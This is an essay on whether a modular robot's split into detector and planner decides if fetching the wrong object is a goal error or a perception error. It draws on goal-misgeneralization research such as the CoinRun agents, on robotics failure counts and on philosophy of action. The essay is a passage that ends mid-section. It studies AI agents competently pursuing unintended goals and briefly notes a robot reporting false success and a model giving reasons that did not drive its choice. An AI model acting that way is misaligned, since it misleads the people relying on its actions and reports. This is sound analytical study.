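# Does Splitting an Agent into Detector and Planner Settle Whether an Error Is One of Goal or Perception?

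## When a robot fetches the wrong object

A robot that follows instructions such as "fetch the mug" must identify the objects around it and choose movements that carry out the instruction. Many robots have a separate part for each job. The *detector* turns sensor data, usually camera images, into labels for objects, and the *planner* uses those labels and a goal to choose actions. A symbol that the detector passes to the planner, such as "mug", is an *interface label*. An agent built from separate parts whose inputs and outputs a person can read is a *modular agent*.

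Suppose someone tells a modular robot to fetch the mug from a kitchen counter that holds a mug and a red bowl. The detector labels the bowl "mug". The planner, whose goal is to bring the mug, computes a path round the kettle, and the arm smoothly picks up the bowl and sets it down in front of the person. This is a *referent error*, which means competent action on an object other than the one the instruction picks out. A robot that reached for the mug and knocked it off the counter would also have failed, but it would have acted on the right object.

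A referent error can be a *perception error*, in which the agent misidentifies what is there, or a *goal error*, in which it pursues the wrong thing. Fetching the bowl looks like a clear perception error. But the robot would bring the bowl just as smoothly if its detector were faultless and the software that turns the spoken instruction into a goal wrote "bowl" instead of "mug". Someone watching the robot could not tell the two cases apart, but it seems an engineer with its logs could do so in a minute.

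*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such robot, an arm that packs and sorts objects on a table. A vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text, labels the objects in view. In the same query, it writes the goal as a relation between those labels, for instance On(crackers, tray). A planner then searches for grasps and movements that make the relation true. The robot failed in 55 of 173 trials, and Shen and colleagues traced every failure to a module: 31 to grasping, 13 to reconstructing the shapes of objects, 6 to the vision-language model and 5 to the planner. The six vision-language model failures were detection errors, but the same model supplies both the labels and the goal, so naming the module would not by itself separate a perception error from a goal error.

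*FIT-MAC* (2026) documents a failure in which a robot was instructed to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box. An object detector found the candidate bowls, a vision-language model chose the one next to the ramekin, and the controller grasped it. *FIT-MAC* traces the failure to target selection rather than control of the arm. Every candidate was a bowl, so the object labels were correct. The vision-language model may have misread the scene or the instruction, and either error would count as a failure of target selection.

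### Goal failures and capability failures

The terms for sorting such cases come from research on trained systems that meet conditions unlike those of their training. In *capability misgeneralization*, an agent loses the competence it had in training, while in *goal misgeneralization* it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues formalized this distinction and ran the first experiments on it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They credit Hubinger and colleagues (2019) and Mikulik (2019) with perhaps the first explicit statement of it.

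Their setting is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding some outcomes. The formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes in the new conditions. In the first, the agent maximises some reward function, and the path has probability p_agt(τ). In the second, the agent is a "device", a rule from observations to actions that need not maximise anything, and the path has probability p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. Langosco and colleagues tested this on simulated paths through a grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that led straight to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random, as a memorised route might after a change of starting point.

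In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) widened the definition to any learning system and added the condition that, in the new setting, the system must still have the capabilities that the *intended* goal requires. If it does not, they call the case a capability failure, however purposeful the behaviour looks. They admit that "capability" is hard to define for a neural network, and provisionally count a system as capable of a task if someone can tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training it from scratch.

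The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level, dodges enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually passing the coin by. This failure was much rarer in other agents they trained with the coin placed randomly in just 2% of levels.

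Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour in two ways. In their introduction, they write that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, but in their results section they write that it "generally ignores the coin completely". Failing to recognise a coin is an error of perception, while ignoring one suggests that the agent has a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats only the second description. The experiments are consistent with both, because the part of the network that estimates future reward gave almost the same value whether or not a coin was in view. That would be equally expected if the agent could not recognise coins or was indifferent to them.

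Another of their experiments is more like the case of the bowl. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues write that this is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines. One could equally say that the agent mistook the gem for the line.

Neither agent had a detector to consult. Each was an *end-to-end agent*, one trained network that maps sensor data and any instruction to actions, with no designed label in between. In robotics, the current form is the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. VLAs make a mistake much like the CoinRun agent's. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without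 changing the instruction. Five of six VLAs then closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been, on whatever was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same, though it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

Zhang and colleagues also examined the networks' attention, the weighting that controls how much one piece of input draws on another. In π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, but in the older, closely related π0 it did not. Attention alone is weak evidence about what moves an arm, so they also cut connections. Under a stricter count, the intact π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route from the instruction through the image to the action reduced that to 0, and blocking the direct route from instruction to action raised it to 64. They conclude that the object's new location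 already guided the arm, but that a shortcut from the instruction to the old location usually overrode it. So "does not recognise" fits π0 better and "recognises but goes elsewhere" fits π0.5, although both arms mostly end up in the same wrong place.

### The definitions applied to the bowl

Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues discuss a robot whose detector passes a false label to its planner, so what their definitions imply for the bowl must be inferred. Because both definitions concern new conditions, we must also assume that the detector's training images included red mugs but no red bowls.

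Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, fetching the bowl is a goal failure, because the robot misses the reward for a mug and its path is well explained by the goal of getting the bowl. The definition does not take into account what the detector registered. Their informal explanation is less decisive. They write that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding the environment's dynamics (how the world responds to actions), and goals to understanding the reward function. The robot understands how a bowl behaves when lifted, but recognizing that the object is a bowl does not clearly belong to either category.

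Experimenters who check for goal misgeneralization would probably reach the same verdict. When an agent scores low, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures how well the agent does at a suspected substitute goal, to rule out plain incompetence. The robot would score perfectly on the substitute goal "bring whatever the detector labels 'mug'."

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define goal misgeneralization as acting optimally for some other goal in new conditions while doing very badly by the intended one. They also assume that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes. Whether that assumption rules out the bowl case depends on what counts as an observation. It does if the robot observes "there is a mug here", but not if the robot observes only pixels and has to infer what the object is.

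Under the condition Shah and colleagues add, the verdict depends on whether fetching a mug requires the capability to recognise mugs. It seems it must, since a robot that cannot tell mugs from bowls cannot reliably fetch mugs, any more than a robot without a gripper can. If the robot lacks this ability, smoothly delivering the bowl is a capability failure. But Shah and colleagues count a system as having a capability if quick tuning can bring it out, and a few dozen labelled photographs of red bowls might be enough to correct the detector. If they are, the robot had the capability all along, and delivering the bowl is again a goal failure. If instead the camera is too coarse to show the difference, quick tuning will not help and the failure is one of capability, even though the robot behaves identically in both cases.

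Two appendices by Shah and colleagues suggest opposite answers. In the first, an assistant books flights using a fixed function that extracts three features of each flight (its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night) and learned weights on those features. The weights serve as the goal, and quick tuning means changing them. The assistant cannot choose the flight with the fewest daytime legs because it lacks the feature needed to do so. The fixed function resembles a detector, so by the same reasoning a robot whose detector has no feature separating bowls from mugs lacks a capability.

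The second appendix describes an image classifier trained on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow. It called any animal in snow a wolf. Shah and colleagues suggest that this can be interpreted as a misgeneralized goal, to detect snow, and they list the classifier's retained capability as "image feature detection". By that reasoning, a detector that labels red things "mug" detects red things competently but has the wrong goal, so the robot's perception error would itself be a goal error in the detector.

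Broader definitions of goal misgeneralization do not settle whether the error is one of goal or perception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes goal misgeneralization as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, which would include the lesson that "red things on counters are mugs". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) acknowledges that goal and capability misgeneralization are often hard to tell apart. The bowl example suggests that more data about the robot's behaviour would not always resolve the difficulty, because part of it is deciding what to count as a capability.

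### Why the verdict matters

The two diagnoses suggest different repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with an agent that plans using a learned transition model, which predicts the state that follows an action, and a learned reward model, which scores the predicted states. Improving the transition model would probably reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal. Similarly, the robot whose goal reads "bowl" will find the bowl more reliably if it has a better detector.

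The robot with the false label needs the same repair under either diagnosis. The obvious fix for a faulty detector is more photographs of red bowls, and more varied training data is also the first remedy that Shah and colleagues propose for goal misgeneralization. An engineer could therefore fix the robot without settling whether its error is one of goal or perception. The diagnosis matters when engineers must choose between retraining the detector and rewriting the goal.

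Researchers also regard goal failures as the more dangerous kind. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent risks only accidents. Shah and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated world that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a guide. When the guide took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, though doing nothing would have brought little or no penalty. There is little evidence beyond such settings. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate goal misgeneralization as only "weakly plausible" because the studies are few, the experiments are narrow, or both.

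The argument from danger also depends more on competence than on goals. A robot that mistakes drain cleaner for cordial pours it as skilfully as a robot that is trying to pour drain cleaner. Referent errors are competent by definition, so calling one a perception error does not make it harmless. The label "perception error" seems to imply that the robot's goal is sound and that correct information would fix its behavior.

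### The two views

There are two competing views on whether a modular design can fulfill that promise. Neither has a founding text in the planning literature, and each combines arguments made separately elsewhere.

On the first view, the logs are enough to show that the error is one of perception, because the goal was "mug" and the detector labeled a bowl "mug". A substitution test can confirm this by replacing the detector's output with the correct labels and checking whether the robot now brings the mug.

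On the second view, a goal written in the detector's labels inherits the detector's mistakes. The planner's effective goal is the set of real objects that would satisfy its goal given how the detector labels them, and that set already includes the red bowl. The logs then show where the fault is, but not whether it is a fault of perception or of goal.

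## The view that separate modules settle the question

Robot builders usually present this view as a practical advantage. Shen and colleagues say they built TiPToP from separate modules partly so that they could trace failures, which they say is difficult with an end-to-end policy. Their claim is only about which module failed. The view goes further and holds that a fault in the detector is an error of perception and a fault in the written goal is an error of goal.

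Even when we know which module failed, we need an argument to show whether the error is one of goal or perception, and that argument has to draw on the philosophy of action as well as machine learning. An engineer can compare the goal with the instruction, and can test the detector without the goal. A correct goal can still lead the agent to the wrong object, and errors of goal and perception need different repairs.

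### Comparing the goal with the instruction

A modular robot stores its goal in a form that a person can read. For the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", TiPToP's vision-language model produced the goal On(crackers_right, tray_right) ∧ On(crackers_left, tray_left), where ∧ means "and". If the formula had put both packets on one tray, a reader could have spotted the mistake before the arm moved.

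The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made a similar comparison in section 32 of *Intention* (1957). A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance" (quoted in Frost 2012, *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*). It would be absurd for him to correct the mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. But if the detective's list says butter and the basket holds margarine, the detective's list needs correcting. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit" (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

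Frost thinks that term is misleading because the two directions are not symmetrical. Every false belief is a mistake, but a man who fails to buy shark tackle in Oxford because no shop there sells it has not made a mistake in performance. Frost still keeps Anscombe's distinction between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance, and the argument about robots depends only on that distinction.

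A modular robot holds the equivalent of both of Anscombe's lists. Its goal is like the shopper's list and its labels are like the detective's. In the kitchen, the goal "mug" agrees with the instruction, but the label "mug" on the bowl is false, so only the label needs correcting. In Anscombe's story, the shopper's list can be his own or one his wife gave him. A robot has both, the instruction that the person speaks and the goal that the software writes, and the two can disagree. If the software writes "bowl", it has miscopied the instruction, and the robot makes a goal error.

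A correct goal does not by itself show that perception was at fault, so an engineer has to examine the detector as well before blaming perception. Anscombe also imagines saying "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. Frost argues that such a mistake can come from clumsiness alone, without any false belief. Robots make this kind of mistake too. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) lists grasping a neighbouring object among failures of execution, along with slips and drops.

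### Testing the detector without the goal

An engineer can test the detector on a thousand photographs of crockery and count its mistakes without running the planner or giving the robot an instruction. Whether a photograph shows a bowl does not depend on what anyone wants, so it seems natural to call the detector's mistakes errors about the world.

Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues (2026) report a test of this kind in *FEIJOA*. In their system, also called FEIJOA, a language model controls a robot by calling tools, one of which searches a recorded 3D scan of the room for objects that match a description. Working out which objects match is called *grounding*. Agarwal and colleagues tested it separately with 103 queries about four scenes and checked the answers by hand. The system found every target and nothing else on 94.2% of queries. The robot did not have to pick anything up, so its grasping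 could not affect the score.

Many of the queries, however, were more complex than a label like "mug". They included "somewhere to put my organic waste" and "least ergonomic keyboard", which a system can't answer without understanding something of what the speaker wants. The search tool alone was exact on only 47.6% of queries. The improvement came from a language model that inspected the candidates, reworded the query and searched again. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a robot should decide what to look for after it receives the instruction, because a description of the room made beforehand may leave out the attribute that matters. That seems right as engineering, but it makes their grounding system less independent of the goal than a detector that only has to tell mugs from bowls.

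### How a right goal leads to the wrong object

The kitchen robot's log will contain the goal "bring the mug" and also a command such as "grasp object 3", where object 3 is the bowl. One might object that this command is also a goal, and plainly the wrong one.

Bernard Williams discusses a man in much the same position in *Internal and external reasons*. The man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Yet if the man does drink it, we can explain why by what he wanted and what he believed, and the explanation has the same form whether the belief is true or false. Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink the stuff, but that he acts rationally relative to his false belief.

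Williams also points out that we can describe the man's desire in two ways. If it is a desire to drink gin, he is wrong about what would satisfy it. If it is a desire to drink what is in this bottle, he has it only because of his false belief. Under both descriptions, his mistake comes from that belief. If he learns that the bottle holds petrol, he will presumably stop wanting to drink from it, but he will still want a gin and tonic.

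"Bring the mug" is like the desire for gin, and "grasp object 3" is like the desire to drink what is in the bottle. If an engineer corrects the labels and runs the planner again, the command changes to "grasp object 2" and the goal stays the same. A robot whose goal was "bring the bowl" would still choose the bowl even if its labels were correct. Williams was asking what people have reason to do, so concluding that the robot's error is one of perception extends his argument.

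The extension works only if the logged goal does not already refer to a particular object. TiPToP's goals may not meet this condition. The symbol crackers_right stands for one packet that the vision-language model has already found in the image. The table in that example also held Goldfish crackers, and if the model had mistaken a packet of those for peanut butter crackers, the formula could have been the same. FEIJOA's records suit the argument better. They contain a query such as "plush toys", then an identifier for each candidate the search returned, and then a command to pick up one of those candidates.

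### Why the two faults need different repairs

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* contains the nearest thing in the alignment literature to an argument for this step, the point that better prediction can make matters worse when the reward model is biased. One of its examples is an agent called PlaNet, which plans with three learned models:

- a state model, q(s_t | o_≤t, a_<t), which estimates the current state s from the observations o and actions a so far;
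- a transition model, p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1});
- a reward model, p(r_t | s_t), where r is the reward.

PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and uses the estimates to refine the sequences. The published argument compares only the transition and reward models, but a small calculation extends it to a detector, which is most like the state model. Suppose the counter holds one mug and one bowl, and the detector swaps their labels with probability *e*. A robot whose goal is "mug" brings the mug with probability 1 − *e*. A robot whose goal is "bowl" brings the mug only when the labels are swapped, which happens with probability *e*. Reducing *e* from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the first robot's rate of bringing the mug from 80% to 95% and lowers the second's from 20% to 5%. An engineer who could not read the goal could therefore learn something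 about it by improving the detector and checking whether the robot brings the mug more or less often.

Repairing the planner does not help with a faulty detector either. *UniManip* (2026) describes a robot system that checks the results of its actions and replans when something has gone wrong. This can correct a failed grasp or a misplaced object, but not a persistent perception error. The kitchen robot would presumably check the bowl it had delivered, label it "mug" again and report success.

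### The substitution test

These steps suggest a test. Let D be the detector the robot used and G its goal. The scene, planner and arm stay the same throughout. S(D, G) is 1 if the robot does what the person asked and 0 otherwise. D* is a corrected detector that labels every object correctly, and G* is a corrected goal that matches the instruction. If the planner or arm behaves partly at random, S becomes the probability of success, which the engineer estimates from repeated runs.

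After a failure, S(D, G) = 0. The engineer corrects one module at a time and reads off the verdict:

- perception error: S(D*, G) = 1 and S(D, G*) = 0;
- goal error: S(D*, G) = 0 and S(D, G*) = 1.

Correcting both modules also serves as a control, because S(D*, G*) should then be 1. If it is 0, something else is wrong. Perhaps the gripper is broken, or there is no mug on the counter.

To apply the test to the mug, suppose the detector has swapped the two labels, so that it labels the bowl "mug" and the mug "bowl". The table compares this robot with one that has a faultless detector and the wrong goal.

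| | Swapped labels, goal "mug" | Correct labels, goal "bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| S(D, G) | 0 | 0 |
| S(D*, G) | 1 | 0 |
| S(D, G*) | 0 | 1 |
| S(D*, G*) | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict | perception error | goal error |

Both robots bring the bowl, but the test tells them apart.

The engineer still needs the test after reading the log, because a detector can make several mistakes in one scene and not all of them affect the outcome. If it has also labelled the kettle "toaster", that label is false but has nothing to do with the bowl. Correcting it would not change the outcome, while correcting the labels on the mug and the bowl would.

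S has to measure success by the person's instruction, because the robot has already succeeded by its own labels. Agarwal and colleagues define success this way, with Sat(s_T, ℓ) = 1 when the final physical state s_T satisfies the instruction ℓ. They specify that the agent cannot use this function to check its own work.

### Failure counts from working robots

Agarwal and colleagues also ran FEIJOA on 50 real-world tasks with Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. Instructions were in ordinary language, such as "clean the whiteboard with the yellow and blue mitt", and the longer tasks needed six or more actions such as picking, placing or wiping. The robot completed 35 tasks, 17 of them after recovering from an earlier failure. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 13 of the 15 failed tasks to the robot's physical skills and the other 2 to "grounding or the agent's reasoning".

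This result is useful to an engineer deciding what to work on next, because it points to the physical skills. It is less useful for telling goal errors from perception errors, because it groups grounding with reasoning. Half of the instructions included at least one target that the robot had to work out, such as "the unhealthy drinks". A robot that brings the wrong can may have misread the can or misjudged what counts as unhealthy, and either mistake could fall into this group. Grounding picked out the wrong object in only one of the 50 trials, so there are few such errors to classify in any case.

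FEIJOA's logs would probably support a finer count, since they record the language model's messages, its tool calls and the results. In another experiment, Agarwal and colleagues took 20 failed placing and wiping steps, rebuilt the information the language model had at that point, and varied only the evidence about the outcome. Given a short status text, the model treated the failed step as done in 9 of the 20 cases. Adding images from before and after the step reduced this to 6, and adding a verdict from a separate model reduced it to 2. Replaying a log in the same way, with the right object in place of the wrong one, would be a substitution test for grounding.

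Other teams draw the boundaries differently. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* covers 231 failures in simulation and separates perception failures, where the robot often never located the target, from "task-grounding" errors, such as choosing the wrong receptacle. This is closer to the distinction between perception and goal errors that the view requires. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) attributes 21.0% of 81 failures to task planning, and in many of these the planner used a working skill on the wrong target or at the wrong stage of the task. A planner that received a false label would also use a working skill on the wrong target, so the description does not by itself rule out a perception error.

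For comparison, *NarrativeFlow* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that produced a motion for grasping an eggplant when the instruction was to place a spatula behind the eggplant. Its error analysis classifies this under "multimodal language comprehension", a category for misinterpretations of the instruction and the image together. FEIJOA's category, "grounding or the agent's reasoning", is just as mixed, even though FEIJOA is modular and the model in *NarrativeFlow* is end-to-end. A modular design makes it possible to count the two kinds of error separately, but only if the error analysis distinguishes them.

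### What the view assumes

The substitution test gives a clear verdict only if a single module is at fault. Failure counts often rely on a similar assumption. *NovaPlan* (2026) counts each failed action against the first stage whose output the next stage cannot reliably use. If a distorted depth estimate leads to an unusable trajectory, the failure is attributed to depth estimation, not tracking. This is sensible when one fault causes the rest, but two faults can also be independent. Suppose the instruction is "fetch the white mug", and the software that writes the goal drops the word "white". The detector labels the mug correctly but also labels the red bowl "mug", and the planner chooses the bowl because it is nearer. Correcting the label would fix the problem because only one "mug" would remain, and correcting the goal would also fix it because the bowl is not white. S(D*, G) and S(D,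 G*) are therefore both 1, and the test gives no single verdict. Experiments would be needed to determine how often this happens in real systems.

The view also assumes that each module has a correct output. *NovaPlan*'s rule does not supply one, at least on a literal reading, because a planner can use the false label "mug" as easily as a true one. Someone has to compare the label with the object and judge that it is wrong. This is easy with a bowl and harder with "the least ergonomic keyboard", and philosophers disagree about what gives a label its meaning. The corrected goal G* raises a similar difficulty. The engineer has to decide what the instruction asks for and then write it in the detector's labels, the only terms the planner can use.

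## The view that separate modules only move the question

On this view, a false label changes what the robot is after, because the planner has no access to mugs except through the label "mug". The effective goal makes this precise. Let d(x) be the label that the detector gives to an object x, and let G be the set of labels that satisfy the planner's goal. The effective goal is then

E = {x : d(x) ∈ G}.

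If the detector makes no errors and G contains only "mug", E is the set of mugs. An engineer could add red bowls to E either by adding a label to G or by altering the detector so that it labels red bowls "mug", and the robot would bring the same objects in both cases.

### Three robots that fetch the same bowl

Three hypothetical robots, not taken from the literature, illustrate the consequences of this view. System 1 has the goal "mug", and its detector's only mistake is labeling red bowls "mug". System 2 has a faultless detector, but the software that writes its goal has written "mug or red bowl". System 3 is System 1 after a programmer has replaced "mug" with "M" in both the detector's output and the goal.

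| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label for a mug | "mug" | "mug" | "M" |
| Label for a red bowl | "mug" | "red bowl" | "M" |
| Label for a white bowl | "white bowl" | "white bowl" | "white bowl" |
| Goal | "mug" | "mug or red bowl" | "M" |
| Effective goal | mugs and red bowls | mugs and red bowls | mugs and red bowls |

Each robot goes to the nearest object that satisfies its goal and plans its path and grasp from the object's measured shape. Under these assumptions, Systems 1 and 2 bring the same object from every counter. If the grasp depended on the label instead, System 1 might reach for a handle on the bowl, which would reveal the difference between the two systems.

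However, System 1's log contains a false label, while System 2's contains a goal that does not match the instruction. The substitution test also distinguishes them, since System 1 brings the mug once its detector is corrected, and System 2 does once its goal is corrected. So far, the example supports the view that separate modules settle the question.

Someone without the logs could try changing the instruction. If asked for a red bowl, System 1 would find none, while System 2 would presumably bring one. But System 2's goal-writing software could have a matching fault for every instruction, so that its goal always allows exactly the objects that System 1's detector and goal would together allow. The two robots would then behave the same way in every scene and under every instruction. Nobody is likely to build such a system by accident, so in practice a fault that appears under many instructions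 is good evidence that the fault is located in the detector.

System 3 is harder for the first view. Consistently changing the names in a program doesn't change how it runs, so System 3 does everything that System 1 does, for the same internal reasons. If "M" means mug, the detector is wrong about red bowls and the robot makes a perception error. If "M" means mug or red bowl, the detector is right every time, and the robot makes a goal error by pursuing M when the person asked for a mug. Someone has to decide which meaning is correct. The same decision is needed for System 1, but a reader may not notice making it because the log uses the word "mug".

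The substitution test depends on the same decision. To correct the detector, the engineer must know whether "M" is a correct label for a red bowl. If it is not, the corrected detector no longer gives the bowl that label, and the robot brings the mug. If it is, the detector needs no correction and the robot still brings the bowl. Rewriting the goal would not help in that case either, because the detector has no label that applies to mugs but not to red bowls. A theory of meaning, for instance one based on the photographs used to train the detector, might settle what "M" means, but the engineer would have to get that theory from somewhere other than the logs.

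### What behaviour leaves open

Systems 1 and 2 illustrate a general result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer can work out what people want from what they do, given that people are often irrational. They assumed the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, the action the person would take in every state. The observer must split π into a reward function R, which scores the actions available in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A split fits the evidence if p(R) = π.

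Their "planner" covers everything between the reward and the behaviour, including biases and false beliefs, so it would include the kitchen robot's detector as well as its planner. System 1 then corresponds to a reward for mugs with a planner that confuses mugs and red bowls, and System 2 to a reward for either object with a planner that makes no mistakes.

The first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The proof takes one line: let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So the behaviour rules out no reward function at all. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three splits that fit every policy:

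- (p_π, 0): the agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless.
- (p_g, R_π): the reward R_π is 1 for the action the agent takes and 0 for every other action, and the "greedy" planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The agent wants to do exactly what it does.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the agent wants to avoid everything it does, and always picks the worst action by its own standard.

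These are plainly bad explanations, but a preference for simplicity favors them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. A short program can construct each of these splits from the policy, so all three are close to the simplest possible. Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair (p, R) from its negative (−p, −R), in which the agent wants the reverse and plans against its own goal.

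They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply these. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because human biases are so intricate. That part of their case does not carry over to robots, since the sensible explanation of a robot with a short goal and a simple planner may not be much more complex. But the theorem itself applies to any policy.

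Stronger assumptions narrow the possibilities but still leave more than one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) finds that even when the observer knows an agent's planning method and environment, the agent's behaviour determines its reward only up to a term that depends on the state. For any bounded function V of the state, adding βE[V(s′)] − V(s) to the reward does not change how the agent acts, where s′ is the next state and β is the discount factor.

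Inference in the other direction, from goals to beliefs, can work well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of professional tennis servers. If a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, and the server's beliefs have a reasonably simple form, an analyst can infer from the direction of the serves how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. An engineer who reads "mug" in a robot's log and blames the detector also treats the goal as known, but System 3's goal is in dispute, unlike the tennis server's.

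### Looking inside the agent

A defender of modular design can reply that the theorem concerns an agent known only by its behaviour. A modular robot's detector and planner are separate programs, so nobody has to infer the split from behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* describes examples of goal misgeneralization as inconclusive partly because researchers could observe what the systems did but not what goal, if any, they had learned.

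Armstrong and Mindermann accept a version of this reply. In an appendix, they imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win, or she may expect to lose and want to flatter Bob by letting him win. Her call fits both explanations, but we could tell them apart by looking at her algorithm. If it estimates her chance of winning, P_win, from the cards and calls when P_win is above 0.5, she wants the money. If it estimates P_win from Bob's behaviour and calls when P_win is below 0.5, she wants Bob to have the money.

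They add that this reading works only if names such as P_win "actually mean what they seem to mean". Suppose someone renames P_win in the second algorithm P_lose. Alice now calls when her estimated chance of losing is below 0.5. She wants the money but misjudges Bob, taking his confidence for a bluff. The algorithm has the same steps and makes the same call, but the explanation for the call is now a mistaken belief instead of an unusual wish. Changing "mug" to "M" has a similar effect.

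*Figuring out what Alice wants*, an online post about the same example, argues that looking inside the algorithm avoids the theorem, because two algorithms with the same behaviour can then count as having different preferences. The post grants that this also requires a normative assumption, that the preferences found inside are the agent's real ones. A commenter objects that one must also decide which parts of a brain hold the person's own preferences. Someone who imagines what a friend wants has a model of the friend's preferences, and an investigator could mistake that model for the person's own preferences.

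The problem is milder for a robot than for a brain. The robot's designers chose the word "mug" and presumably documented that it stands for mugs. If we accept the documentation, System 1 makes a perception error, and so does System 3, since its programmer only changed a name. That verdict seems right, but the separation of the modules shows only that the fault is in the detector. It counts as a fault of perception because of what the designers meant by the label.

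### The bowl next to the cookie box

So far, the disputed module has been a detector that names objects. Robots also contain modules that are harder to assign to either goal or perception. One example is the selector in *FIT-MAC*, the vision-language model that chose the bowl next to the ramekin instead of the one next to the cookie box.

The system first turns the instruction into a structured record, with one field for the target object and another for the phrase describing its location. The detector draws boxes around the candidates. When the choice is unclear, the selector receives the instruction, the phrase and the numbered boxes, and returns a box number, a confidence and a reason. The system then keeps the chosen bowl as its target until something triggers a correction.

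There is a good case for calling the selector's mistake a perception error. Which bowl stands beside the cookie box is a fact about the table, and the selector got it wrong despite having the right phrase to work from, if the record was correct. But the number it outputs also serves as a goal, because it is the first statement of what the arm should do as well as the last result of looking at the scene. The controller never deals with the cookie box. It receives a bowl to grasp, and it would have grasped the other one if the selector had chosen it.

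The selector's stated reason might help an engineer decide which kind of error it made, although a model can give a reason that played no part in its choice. "This bowl is beside the cookie box" would point to a misread scene, while "the instruction asks for the bowl beside the ramekin" would look more like an error of goal. Neither description fits if the selector judged every distance correctly and read the instruction correctly, but had a looser standard for "next to" than the speaker. It would then be wrong about which arrangement of objects the words describe, and calling that a perception error requires treating the speaker's standard as a fact about the scene.

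*FIT-MAC* does not need to classify an error as one of goal or perception, because it uses the categories "target failure" and "execution failure". A target failure is any mistake about which object or place the instruction picks out. An execution failure occurs when the target is right but the movement goes wrong. In one logged run, the selector chose the correct bowl but the arm headed for another, and the system recorded an execution failure. An arm over the wrong bowl can therefore be either kind of failure, depending on where the fault arose.

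These categories are useful for repair. After a target failure, the system runs the detector again, matches the candidates to the instruction and rewrites the prompt for the underlying vision-language-action model. In one set of simulated tasks with objects moved from their usual places, the robot succeeded in 94% of episodes with this correction and 70% without it. In a set where the instruction identifies an object by its location, the figures were 41% and 25%. But when the instructions in that second set changed instead, success was 38% with the correction and 41% without it. Where the correction works, it uses a better look at the scene to give the controller a new target, so it corrects perception by changing a goal.

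### One repair for two kinds of failure

Zhao's thesis (2025), *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, claims more explicitly that one repair can reduce both kinds of failure. It studies planning agents that imagine a state they might reach, called a target, and then head for it. Formally, a target represents a set of states, and an indicator function h returns 1 for states in the set and 0 for all others. The effective goal has the same form, and the detector and the stored goal together serve as h.

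The agents sometimes generate targets that they cannot reach. In one of Zhao's test games, an agent must collect a sword and a shield before fighting a monster, and can never drop either. Once it has the sword, it cannot reach any target in which it has no sword. For one agent, about 3% of the generated targets were states that could not exist in the game, and about 5% were real states that it could no longer reach. An agent that accepts such a target may plan a route to victory through it.

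Zhao's remedy is an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target, so that the agent can reject hopeless ones. After each step from state s to state s′, the estimate for target g moves towards one more than the estimate from the new state:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

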